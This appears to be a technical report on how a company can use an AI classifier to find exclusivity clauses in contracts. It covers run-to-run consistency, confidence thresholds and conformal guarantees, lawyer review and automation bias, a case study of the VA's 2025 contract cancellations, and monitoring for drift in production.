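*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests agreement between runs on contracts. Models received a contract and a statement about it, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information, and had to decide whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Four models judged one statement for each of 93 contracts 12 times, while the other statements shown and the answers requested varied.

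| Model | Questions with 12 identical answers | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 84 | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92.1% |

Disagreement among a model's repeated answers was a useful warning of error. On the 17 questions where Claude Sonnet 5 did not give the same answer all 12 times, it was right only about half the time. But its unanimous answers were still wrong in 8% of cases, and the most consistent model's unanimous answers were the least reliable. A majority vote of three answers changed accuracy by only −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points, because voting cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. The samples are small, and the task is harder than finding an exclusivity clause, so the error rates may not apply to that simpler task.

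On hard questions, a model's repeated answers can agree and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check, two Claude models picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the questions are unusually difficult, but these shared errors are a reason not to treat two models from different companies as independent reviewers.

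### A test on IT support tickets

Gupta's October 2026 study is the closest tested parallel to the company's problem. It uses 47,837 requests to an IT help desk, each in one of eight categories. The system can send a request to a department automatically or leave it for a person to sort. Gupta assumed that a correct automatic decision costs nothing, sorting by a person costs 1 and a wrong automatic decision costs 5, so automatic routing is worthwhile when the answer is at least 80% likely to be right. The table shows the results for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

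| Confidence threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Correct among those | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta chose the 0.60 threshold on separate data before seeing these results, and it cut costs by 38%. A stricter threshold gave fewer errors but cost more, because people had to sort more tickets. Three other trained classifiers saved about as much. After repair, seven of the eight language model configurations never reached 80% confidence, so they routed nothing, and the eighth routed only 19 of 1,000 tickets. These were small or older models, though, and their prompts gave category names without definitions, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model with a careful prompt would do.

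The savings may not carry over to contracts. A miss costs the company 200 times as much as a review, compared with five times in Gupta's study, so the company needs 99.5% confidence where Gupta needed 80%. Even the strictest threshold in the table falls slightly short of that. It helps that 95% of the company's contracts lack the clause, since most "no clause" answers are easy to get right. However, the clause may be on page 14 of a contract, whereas half the tickets had 175 characters or fewer. A missed clause may also go unnoticed, because nobody sends the contract back as a department would a misrouted ticket.

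Newer models show the same trade-off. GLiDE, a model from Allahyar and colleagues, scores a fixed list of answers in one step and returns a probability for each. On a mixed set of tasks, 81.5% of its answers were correct. Among the 56% of answers in which its confidence was at least 90%, 97.4% were correct. Its calibration error varied from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions, so the company would have to measure it again on contracts.

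### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee that holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the general method. A version that suits the company sets the threshold using only contracts known to contain the clause.

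Suppose lawyers find 139 contracts with an exclusivity clause in a random sample. The company sorts these by score and takes the seventh-lowest score as its threshold, and lawyers review any new contract that scores at or above it. A new contract with the clause is equally likely to land in any of the 140 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 7/140, or 5%. On average, therefore, at least 95% of contracts with the clause will go to a lawyer. For *n* sampled contracts with the clause and an acceptable miss rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

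The guarantee does not limit the lawyers' workload. If the scores were random numbers, the guarantee would still hold, but the lawyers would read about 95% of the portfolio. The guaranteed 95% is also an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With any one sample of 139, the share that reaches a lawyer will usually be between 91% and 98%. A company that wants 95% confidence in a minimum recall still needs the kind of test described for release.

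The average can also conceal a weak group. The classifier's recall is 90% overall but 81% on old scans. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) describes the same problem in texts in several languages. A single threshold was too lenient for the difficult languages and stricter than necessary for the easy ones. A separate threshold for each language met the target for every language, but people had to review far more texts in some languages than in others. The company could set a separate threshold for scans if it had enough scanned contracts with the clause.

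Similar guarantees exist for passages. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) describes a method that selects passages from a document so that the selection includes all the relevant ones with a chosen probability. A lawyer could then read the selection instead of the whole contract, though the selection becomes long if the scores are poor.

All these guarantees assume that new contracts come from the same mix as the ones used to set the threshold. A new template breaks that assumption. Suppose a large supplier moves its exclusivity clause into a pricing schedule, in wording the classifier doesn't recognise, and 40 of the next 500 contracts with exclusivity clauses use this form. All 40 score close to zero and go unread. Even if 95% of the other 460 reach a lawyer, the total is 437 of 500, or 87%. The company couldn't detect the problem from the scores, because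 these contracts score as low as those that lack the clause.

Calibrated probabilities fail in the same way. Fisch and colleagues trained a second model on artificially altered data to hold back cases where the first model's confidence was likely to be unreliable. This cut calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard methods in tests on images and lung scans. The method helps only if the alterations resemble later changes, and it's hard to predict how a supplier's lawyers will redraft a contract.

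### Testing the classifier and its reviewers together

Sending a contract to a lawyer helps only if the lawyer finds the clause. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of automated predictions in legal cases, warns that passing a case to a person "is not a guaranteed improvement". Chatrath and colleagues, who work for Scale AI, propose judging the software and its reviewers as one system. Their READY framework (September 2026) calculates

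reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewers get right. The user sets a target and finds the cheapest threshold that meets it on one set of cases. The user then freezes the threshold and tests it on a second set, where the lower confidence limit has to reach the target.

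Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records, using each system's stated confidence to decide which audits a clinician would review. The target was 76% accuracy, and a system qualified only if the lower limit of its accuracy estimate met that target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could qualify only if clinicians reviewed every case. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with review of just 10.9% of cases, but did not qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%.

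Instead of having clinicians review these cases, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which capped every system's reliability at 90%. They also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A company can compare a figure like this with its own lawyers' measured accuracy.

The formula needs adapting for contracts because it counts a miss and a false flag as equal errors. READY allows a separate limit on serious errors, which the company could apply to misses. The company could also use recall for the whole process. Recall was 81% when the lawyers read only the flagged contracts and recognised 90% of the clauses in them. If they also read the extra 2,360 contracts, they would see 99.4% of the clauses and recognise 90% of those, which raises recall to 89.5%. Lowering the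 threshold further could add at most half a percentage point, so the company would do better to spend the money on more accurate review.

### Confident misses

The main weakness of routing by confidence is that lawyers never review the errors the model makes with high confidence. Even for GLiDE, which has a low calibration error, 0.72% of all answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 95%. Raising the threshold catches some of these errors but not the ones with the highest confidence.

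The lawyers' corrections will not reveal the problem either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when people use confidence to choose which outputs to review, they never check the rest for correctness. If the company recalibrates its classifier using only the contracts its lawyers have read, it learns nothing about the 7,000 they haven't.

The remedy is to run an elusion test on the accepted contracts as well, including those with the lowest scores. Reading a random 5% of the 7,000, or 350 contracts, costs $17,500. The sample has only a 14% chance of including at least one of the three misses, so it is a poor way to recover individual clauses. It is much better at exposing a systematic failure. If the 7,000 also included the 40 contracts on the supplier's new template, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

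## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A lawyer can correct a classifier's error only by reading the contract and noticing the error. The company decides which contracts its lawyers read, but it has less control over whether they notice the errors, because people who check an AI that is usually right tend to accept many of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones.

### Four levels of review

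The company's lawyers could read every contract, every flagged contract, only the contracts the classifier is uncertain about, or a random sample. Suppose a lawyer checking a flag always recognises a false one, but a lawyer reading an unflagged contract has only a 60% chance of finding a clause the classifier missed. These clauses are likely to be harder to find than most, and the lawyer may already have seen the words "no clause found". Checking a flag takes five minutes, and reading an unflagged contract for exclusivity takes 15.

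A lawyer who reads only the outputs the classifier is uncertain about skips those with the highest and lowest scores. If the lawyer skips 300 high-scoring flags, ten of them false, and the 7,000 lowest-scoring unflagged contracts, three of which should have been flagged, the lawyer will miss all 13 errors.

| What the lawyers read | Contracts | Hours | False flags left | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
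| Every contract | 10,000 | 2,390 | 0 | 20 |
| Every flag | 640 | 53 | 0 | 50 |
| Uncertain outputs | 2,700 | 620 | 10 | 22 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 240 | 171 | 47 |

Reading only the flagged contracts takes little time and removes all 190 false flags, but it cannot find the 50 contracts the classifier missed. Reading every contract takes 45 times as long and still leaves 20 misses. Reading the uncertain outputs takes about a quarter as long as reading every contract and catches almost as many of the misses, because 47 of the 50 are among the 2,360 unflagged contracts with the highest scores.

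Reviewing a sample corrects few errors, but it lets the company estimate how many there are. That estimate is only as accurate as the lawyers' reading. The 1,000 sampled contracts would include about five misses, of which the lawyers would find three. The company would then conclude that the classifier had missed 30 clauses in the whole portfolio, when it had missed 50.

The figures in the table also depend on the lawyers accepting every correct flag. If they wrongly reject one in ten, as in the earlier examples, they lose 45 clauses. Reading every contract then yields 405 + 30 = 435 of the 500 clauses, or 87%. Accepting every flag without review would have yielded 90%. In this example, a full review lowers recall whenever the lawyers reject more than 30 of the 450 correct flags.

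### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. For example, a lawyer might skim page 14 of a contract because the classifier has reported "no exclusivity clause." Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the problem is much older than current AI and is well documented in aviation.

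Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The same lawyer might read page 14 carefully, find a promise to buy "all requirements" from the supplier, and take it for an ordinary term about quantities because they don't expect an exclusivity clause. This could happen just as easily if a colleague had told them the contract had no such clause, so telling lawyers to distrust the software may do little to prevent it.

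Contract review encourages both biases because the classifier is so often right. Among the company's unflagged contracts, one in 187 contains a missed clause. A lawyer who reads 30 a day would find one about every six working days, or one every 78 working days if reading only the 7,000 contracts with the lowest scores. A lawyer who agreed with every "no clause" output without opening the file would be right 99.5% of the time. The company therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they are right about unflagged contracts.

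It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular error. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the correct outcome of a reviewed decision is often unknown. The company can usually tell whether a contract contains an exclusivity clause, but its lawyers might have overlooked the clause even without the software. To separate the two causes, the company could give the same contracts to two groups of lawyers and show only the first group the classifier's output. If the first group finds 60% of the clauses the classifier missed and the second finds 80%, the output accounts for 20 of the 40 percentage points that the first group missed, and lawyers would have overlooked the other 20 anyway.

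Laux and Ruschemeier list individual, motivational and organisational causes of automation bias, as well as the design of the software. They doubt that it is enough to make reviewers aware of the bias, as EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to do.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose questions so that the model would answer three of the four correctly.

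Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so always copying its answer would have been more accurate than the average participant. Participants raised the odds they gave to the model's answer by less when it was wrong, but even then they more than doubled them.

Checking did not help because participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Each participant faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. But the overall score of 71% implies that participants also gave about 103 wrong answers in total to questions that the model got right. The company's lawyers likewise introduce more errors than they correct if they reject 45 correct flags and find 30 missed clauses.

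Even the figure of 72 overstates how well the participants did, because in 20 of those cases GPT-3.5 itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong, and the repeated-run tests on contracts described earlier found many consistently wrong answers.

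People had more time and better sources in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For every wrong answer, experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

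The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer. In both groups, the research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, since people who expect an answer to be right more easily notice sources that support it.

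These results do not measure how often lawyers would miss errors in contracts. The participants were not lawyers, their unaided answers were barely better than guessing, and both models date from 2023. A lawyer who checks an exclusivity flag can read the contract, which settles most questions that a web search would leave open. Expertise probably matters too. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study with more encouraging results and found that its participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked.

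This advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and others in which an AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger models persuaded the judges more often, and the judges' accuracy fell as a result. A current model will make fewer mistakes about exclusivity than GPT-3.5, but a lawyer may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Do lawyers and AI do better together?

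A lawyer working with a classifier often does worse than the better of the two alone, even though they could in principle correct each other when they make different mistakes. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The review found no overall difference either way in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

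Teams of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when they made decisions and to gain when they created content. The team usually beat both the people and the AI working alone if the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. One explanation is that people who know the subject well can tell when to overrule the AI.

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, a 2025 study by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, measured how often lawyers and AI tools produced reliable contract drafts. Lawyers working alone did so 56.7% of the time, AI tools alone 57%, and lawyers using the tools 61.5%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers*.

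According to LawNext, the study gave 30 drafting tasks, from single clauses to complex commercial arrangements, to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Drafts counted as "reliable" if they were factually accurate and legally adequate, as judged by automated scoring and expert reviewers. A score based on 30 tasks has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the best tool (73.3%) beat the best lawyer (70%) by the equivalent of one task. The gain of about 4.5 points when lawyers and AI tools worked together is therefore only weak evidence of a benefit.

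The gain fits the pattern in the 2024 review because drafting is content creation. The review found losses for decisions, and classification is a series of decisions. A lawyer improving an AI draft can also see the whole draft, including its faults. But when a classifier misses an exclusivity clause, the lawyer sees only an unflagged contract that looks like thousands of others.

The study is more useful for its examples of errors that only the lawyers or only the AI tools made. When the task called for a 10% penalty, every AI tool wrote 10% and one lawyer wrote 9%. When the details of the parties were in a screenshot, only the lawyer extracted them completely. The company would benefit from such differences if its lawyers caught the oddly worded clauses that the classifier misses and the classifier flagged the clauses that tired lawyers skip.

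It is doubtful that lawyers are better than AI at finding clauses. In Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, lawyers scored no higher than 80.2% on any of seven tasks, and they trailed the AI tools on document analysis and data extraction, the tasks closest to finding clauses. If the pattern in the 2024 review holds, lawyers who freely overrule a good classifier could make its results worse, although Harvey's test of its own tool suggested the opposite.

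### Designing the reviewer's task

One common proposal is to have the lawyer decide before seeing the classifier's output. Everyone in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered first, yet their average confidence in the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after they consulted the model. Answering first therefore does not prevent deference. It may reduce it, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the model's answer first.

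The company would also have a record of what the lawyer thought before seeing the classifier's output. It could then send every disagreement between lawyer and classifier to a second lawyer. Suppose the lawyers read all 10,000 contracts this way, find 30 of the 50 missed clauses and overlook 45 of the clauses that the classifier flagged. If the second lawyer settles the disagreements correctly, the company ends up with 480 of the 500 clauses. If the first lawyer's answer were final, it would have 435. But the lawyers couldn't use the flags to save time, so reading the 640 flagged contracts would take 160 hours instead of 53.

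Another proposal is to show the reviewer arguments for both answers. In the first experiment, half of the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before they questioned the model. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their probability estimates were also less accurate, because the model was right three times out of four and trusting it was a reasonable strategy. The method looks most useful for contracts that the company already has reason to doubt. Using it on the 7,000 contracts with the lowest scores would require 7,000 arguments that the clause is present, although only three of those contracts contain it.

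Lawyers can check a flag much faster when they are shown the source passage. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai survey of 72 lawyers who use AI, 35% said easier checking would do most to increase their use of it, and 21% said better accuracy would. The lawyer should see the passage on the original page, with the surrounding text. As earlier tests showed, a model's extract often drops a condition, and OCR can reproduce a struck-out number without the strikethrough. A lawyer who sees only the extracted words can't detect either error.

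No passage in an unflagged contract reached the threshold for exclusivity, but the software could still show the lawyer the three that scored highest. If reading them takes two minutes per contract, checking the 860 highest-scoring unflagged contracts would take 29 hours instead of 215. If 35 of those contracts contain a missed clause, and the three passages include it in only 25, the lawyer can find at most 25 by reading those passages. The lawyer may not read the rest of the contract, so the company should record these contracts as partly checked.

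The software's confidence score is more useful for choosing which contracts to review than for showing to reviewers. Researchers have proposed showing reviewers how uncertain the software is, and a low score may well make a lawyer more careful. However, a lawyer who sees "99.9% confident" has even less reason to read the contract closely.

The company can plant known errors to test how attentive its reviewers are. It takes 50 contracts that contain an exclusivity clause, removes their flags and mixes them with the unflagged contracts awaiting review. If the lawyers find the clause in 30 of the 50, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The company restores the flags afterwards.

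Planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are. The company would mostly plant clauses that its classifier had found, and those are likely to have more ordinary wording than the ones it missed. Planting misses found in earlier elusion tests would be more realistic. Adding 50 contracts with planted errors to the 860 also raises the share with the clause from 4% to 9%, which may make the lawyers more alert. If so, the company has a reason to keep planting errors during ordinary review, although lawyers would then spend time on contracts whose answers it already knows.

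A second review is most valuable where the first made the most harmful mistakes. If the lawyers reject 235 flags, 45 of them wrongly, a second lawyer can recheck all 235 in about 20 hours and recover most of the 45 clauses, which is more clauses per hour than any other step in the example finds.

For unflagged contracts, the benefit of a second reading depends on how independent the second lawyer is of the first. After one lawyer has read the 860 contracts with the highest scores, 14 of their 35 missed clauses remain. A second lawyer who also has a 60% chance of finding each one would find about eight. At $50 per contract, each clause found would cost roughly $5,100, about half the $10,000 average cost of a miss. If the second lawyer knows the first one's answer, or tends to overlook the same wording, the chance might be only 30%. Each clause found would then cost about $10,200, slightly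 more than a miss. The company should therefore hide the first lawyer's answer and, if possible, choose a second lawyer with different experience.

A second lawyer who reviews only the contracts on which the first lawyer and the classifier disagree will miss any error they both made. The second lawyer therefore also needs to review a sample of the contracts in which neither found a clause.

Rewarding accuracy has produced no clear benefit so far. Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 participants in their second experiment $15 for each correct answer. These participants scored 74% to 75%, compared with 72% to 74% for earlier participants, who were not offered this bonus. The instructions had also changed, so the effect of the bonus can't be isolated. A bonus would be even harder to design for contract review, because a lawyer who accepted every "no clause" output would earn it 99.5%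 of the time. The company would have to base the bonus on planted errors.

### Time and authority at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Contract reviews at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 show how deadlines and lines of authority affect human checking, with or without AI. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, worked with VA senior advisers to find contracts to cancel. VA's inspector general examined the process in report 25-03033-230, published in September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' blog post *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) summarizes the report in detail.

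On 21 February 2025, officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions. A contract action can be a whole contract or a single order under one (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The officials had less than 11 hours to review the list, obtain approval from deputy under secretaries and report back. The company's lawyers need 15 minutes to look for a single clause. At 15 minutes per contract action, the reviews alone would have kept 24 people busy for the full 11 hours. Deciding whether a hospital can do without a service probably takes longer than looking for a clause.

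Some offices did not finish, but senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway, the director of the department's Category Management Support Office told the inspector general, according to Bureaucracy Times. The department's questionnaire covered, among other things, whether a contract provided direct care to veterans or required skills that the department could not hire, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly. Staff also had little room to object, because they had to justify keeping a contract in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, according to an internal email obtained by ProPublica.

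ABC News (2025) reported on 26 February that the hundreds of contracts due for cancellation included legally required inspections of medical equipment, and that the department was reversing some of the decisions. Lavingia had not yet written his tool, so it cannot have caused these errors.

The Department of Veterans Affairs announced its first large set of contract cancellations on 5 March in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). It said the employees responsible for each contract had been able to stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans. Objections seem to have had some effect, since *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the department originally planned 875 cancellations. But authority to overrule is of little use to reviewers who have no time to read the contract, or whose superiors go ahead without waiting for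 an answer.

Lavingia joined the department on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica found that the tool ran on older OpenAI models and read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

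The tool gave a reason for each decision, and a wrong reason could sound sensible. It marked a contract for internet service as munchable because the service was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. In another case, it found none of the details it searched for but still recommended cancellation, on the assumption that the contract was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, described in the contract as "critical safety devices". A reviewer could have caught this mistake quickly, but only by opening the contract.

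Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave department employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". He added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* quotes him as calling the process "a deliberative, multi-level review" that included the career employees responsible for the contracts.

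It was right to review every contract this tool flagged, because the harmful error was marking a needed contract as dispensable. It is much less clear how well the review worked. ProPublica identified about two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the department later cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since the department had been drawing up its own lists for weeks. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decisions.

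The inspector general examined the wider process and found that from February to June 2025, a period that includes the weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool, contracting officials received at least 47 orders to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. Some of the lists they worked from contained the same contract action twice. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the department nevertheless generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts. Those requirements govern how an agency ends a contract, so an agency can meet them and still end the wrong one.

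The department terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined. Some of the other 1,775 were reinstated contracts, but according to Bureaucracy Times, many were orders for items such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps that had already ended when the department listed them as terminated. The 1,775 figure therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers overruled a proposed cancellation.

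A check of the totals would have exposed some of the errors without anyone reading a contract. The department said in March 2025 that its roughly 90,000 contracts were worth more than $67 billion. The tool's 1,100 contracts at $34 million each would have totaled $37 billion, more than half of that. People working without the tool made similar mistakes. Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, reports that the department first valued the terminated contracts at $120.9 billion, far more than its stated total for all contracts. One contract action listed at over $21 billion was worth $74 million.

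The people who maintain the classifier also need to see reviewers' corrections, whether the classifier flagged a contract wrongly or missed one. When ProPublica examined Lavingia's prompt, the only clarifications it found that responded to past errors were about contracts the tool had failed to mark for cancellation. Lavingia said staff corrected the tool's list, but that does not stop the tool from making the same mistakes on the next list.

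The department had no database for tracking its decisions until April 2025. The company can avoid that problem by logging, for each contract, the classifier's output, each lawyer's decision and the time spent on it, and the name of anyone who overruled the lawyer. If the log shows that a lawyer confirmed 200 unflagged contracts in an eight-hour day, an average of under two and a half minutes each, the company can have someone else reread a sample.

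## Monitoring accuracy in production

A release test measures accuracy on the contracts a company holds at the time. Suppose the company has processed its first 10,000 contracts and now receives 1,000 new or renewed ones a month. At first these resemble the old ones, and 50 a month contain an exclusivity clause. The classifier flags 45 of those 50, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 19 others. Even if the company keeps the same model, prompt and thresholds, recall can still fall because the contracts change or because the correct labels do.

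### Kinds of drift

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The wording, layout or quality of the contracts | A large supplier moves its exclusivity clause into a pricing schedule, or a new office sends poor scans |
| Prevalence drift | The share of contracts with the clause | The company buys a distributor, and the share with an exclusivity clause rises from 5% to 10% |
| Concept drift | The right answer for the same text | A new law, or the company's own revised definition, treats a promise to buy 90% of one's supplies as exclusivity |

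Input drift can occur when only the mix of familiar file types changes. If old scans, where recall is 81% compared with 96% on other files, grow from 40% to two-thirds of the contracts with the clause, overall recall drops from 90% to 86%, even though the classifier handles each type of file as well as before.

Prevalence drift can look like a loss of recall. If the number of contracts with an exclusivity clause doubles from 50 to 100 of the 1,000 monthly contracts and recall stays at 90%, the elusion rate rises from 0.53% to 1.12%. The number of flags also rises, from 64 to 108, which shows that the clause has become more common.

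Concept drift can be sudden. Suppose a classifier flags 45 of the 50 contracts a month that meet a definition. If the definition then expands to include 90% purchase promises, which appear in ten more contracts a month, and the classifier flags none of those, recall falls to 45 of 60, or 75%, on the day of the change.

The remedy depends on the kind of drift. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested a model that sorts users' requests and answers only when it is confident. When requests outside its categories became more common, the accuracy of its accepted answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old labelled data to match the new mix raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the right answers changed but the requests did not. New labels restored accuracy after a mild change of this kind, but the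 share of requests answered again fell by about half. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system accepted no answers.

Evidence from other legal texts suggests that contract classifiers probably lose accuracy over time, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly. *ChronosLex* (2024) found that legal text classifiers got worse over time, and left contract analysis to future work. In *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a study of software that searches for precedents of the European Court of Human Rights, the performance of trained models declined more than that of a keyword method between 2018 and 2022, because later judgments increasingly cited cases that were absent from the models' training data.

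### Signals that need no labels

The company can track several things every day without asking a lawyer to read a contract:

- the share of contracts that the classifier flags
- the distribution of its scores
- the share of files from which the software extracts little or no text
- the distance between each new contract and the most similar earlier one, which the software can calculate by turning each text into a list of numbers.

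*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) adds rejection rates and manual review volume as signals, and concludes that no single signal detects every kind of failure.

A common way to compare two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The company sorts contracts into groups by score. If *pᵢ* is the share in group *i* at release, *qᵢ* is the share this month and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

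divergence = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap at all.

At release, 6.4% of the company's contracts were flagged, and the three unflagged groups, from highest scores to lowest, held 8.6%, 15% and 70%. Suppose a supplier's new template causes five more misses a month, all with very low scores. The flagged share falls to 5.9%, the lowest group grows to 70.5%, and the divergence is 0.00006. Suppose instead that recall is unchanged, but the company receives 1,000 additional simple non-disclosure agreements, all with very low scores. This harmless change produces a divergence of 0.016, about 300 times as large.

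A fall in recall can also be hard to detect from the flag rate. If recall falls from 90% to 80%, monthly flags drop from 64 to 59, but the number varies by about eight from month to month by chance.

Experiments in other fields confirm that changes in the data are a poor guide to loss of accuracy. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a survey on mental health at work and gradually weakened the link between one answer and whether the person sought treatment. The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but three kinds of monitor, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave no reliable alarm. Because the researchers designed the simulation to keep the inputs unchanged, it shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

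*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on data where accuracy was known to have fallen. With 50 unlabelled examples, the methods detected the drop 4% to 83% of the time on one set of photographs and 23% to 99% of the time on tissue slides. On hospital records that changed over several years with little loss of accuracy, the researchers' own method raised fewer false alarms than the others. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (November 2026), an alarm based on changes in the input went off for 43% of harmless radio samples of one kind but only 13% of badly degraded samples of another.

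Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 1.00 for two drift detectors on two wireless tasks. The company can't assume it would do as well with contracts, and it would need labeled contracts to find out.

These signals still help decide where lawyers should look. A jump in extraction failures is worth investigating without a statistical test, because the classifier cannot find a clause in text it never received. If 15 contracts arrive that resemble each other but nothing in the archive, a lawyer can read five of them in about an hour and a quarter. But recall may have fallen even if every signal is normal.

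### What lawyers' corrections leave out

The company's lawyers check every flag, so their corrections provide labels at no extra cost. These labels are unsuitable for measuring recall because of verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines who gets a reliable second check. A hospital that performs biopsies only on patients with a positive scan learns how many positive scans were wrong but not how many tumours the scans missed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem for social media platforms, where as few as one in 1,000 of the posts left online may break the rules.

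In a normal month, the lawyers confirm 45 of 64 flags, so precision is 70%. If recall falls to 80%, they confirm 40 of 59, or 68%. Such a small change would attract no attention, even though the number of missed clauses has doubled. The bias gets worse if the company retrains its classifier on these corrections alone. The classifier then gets many examples of false flags and none of missed clauses, which may make it less likely to flag clauses at all.

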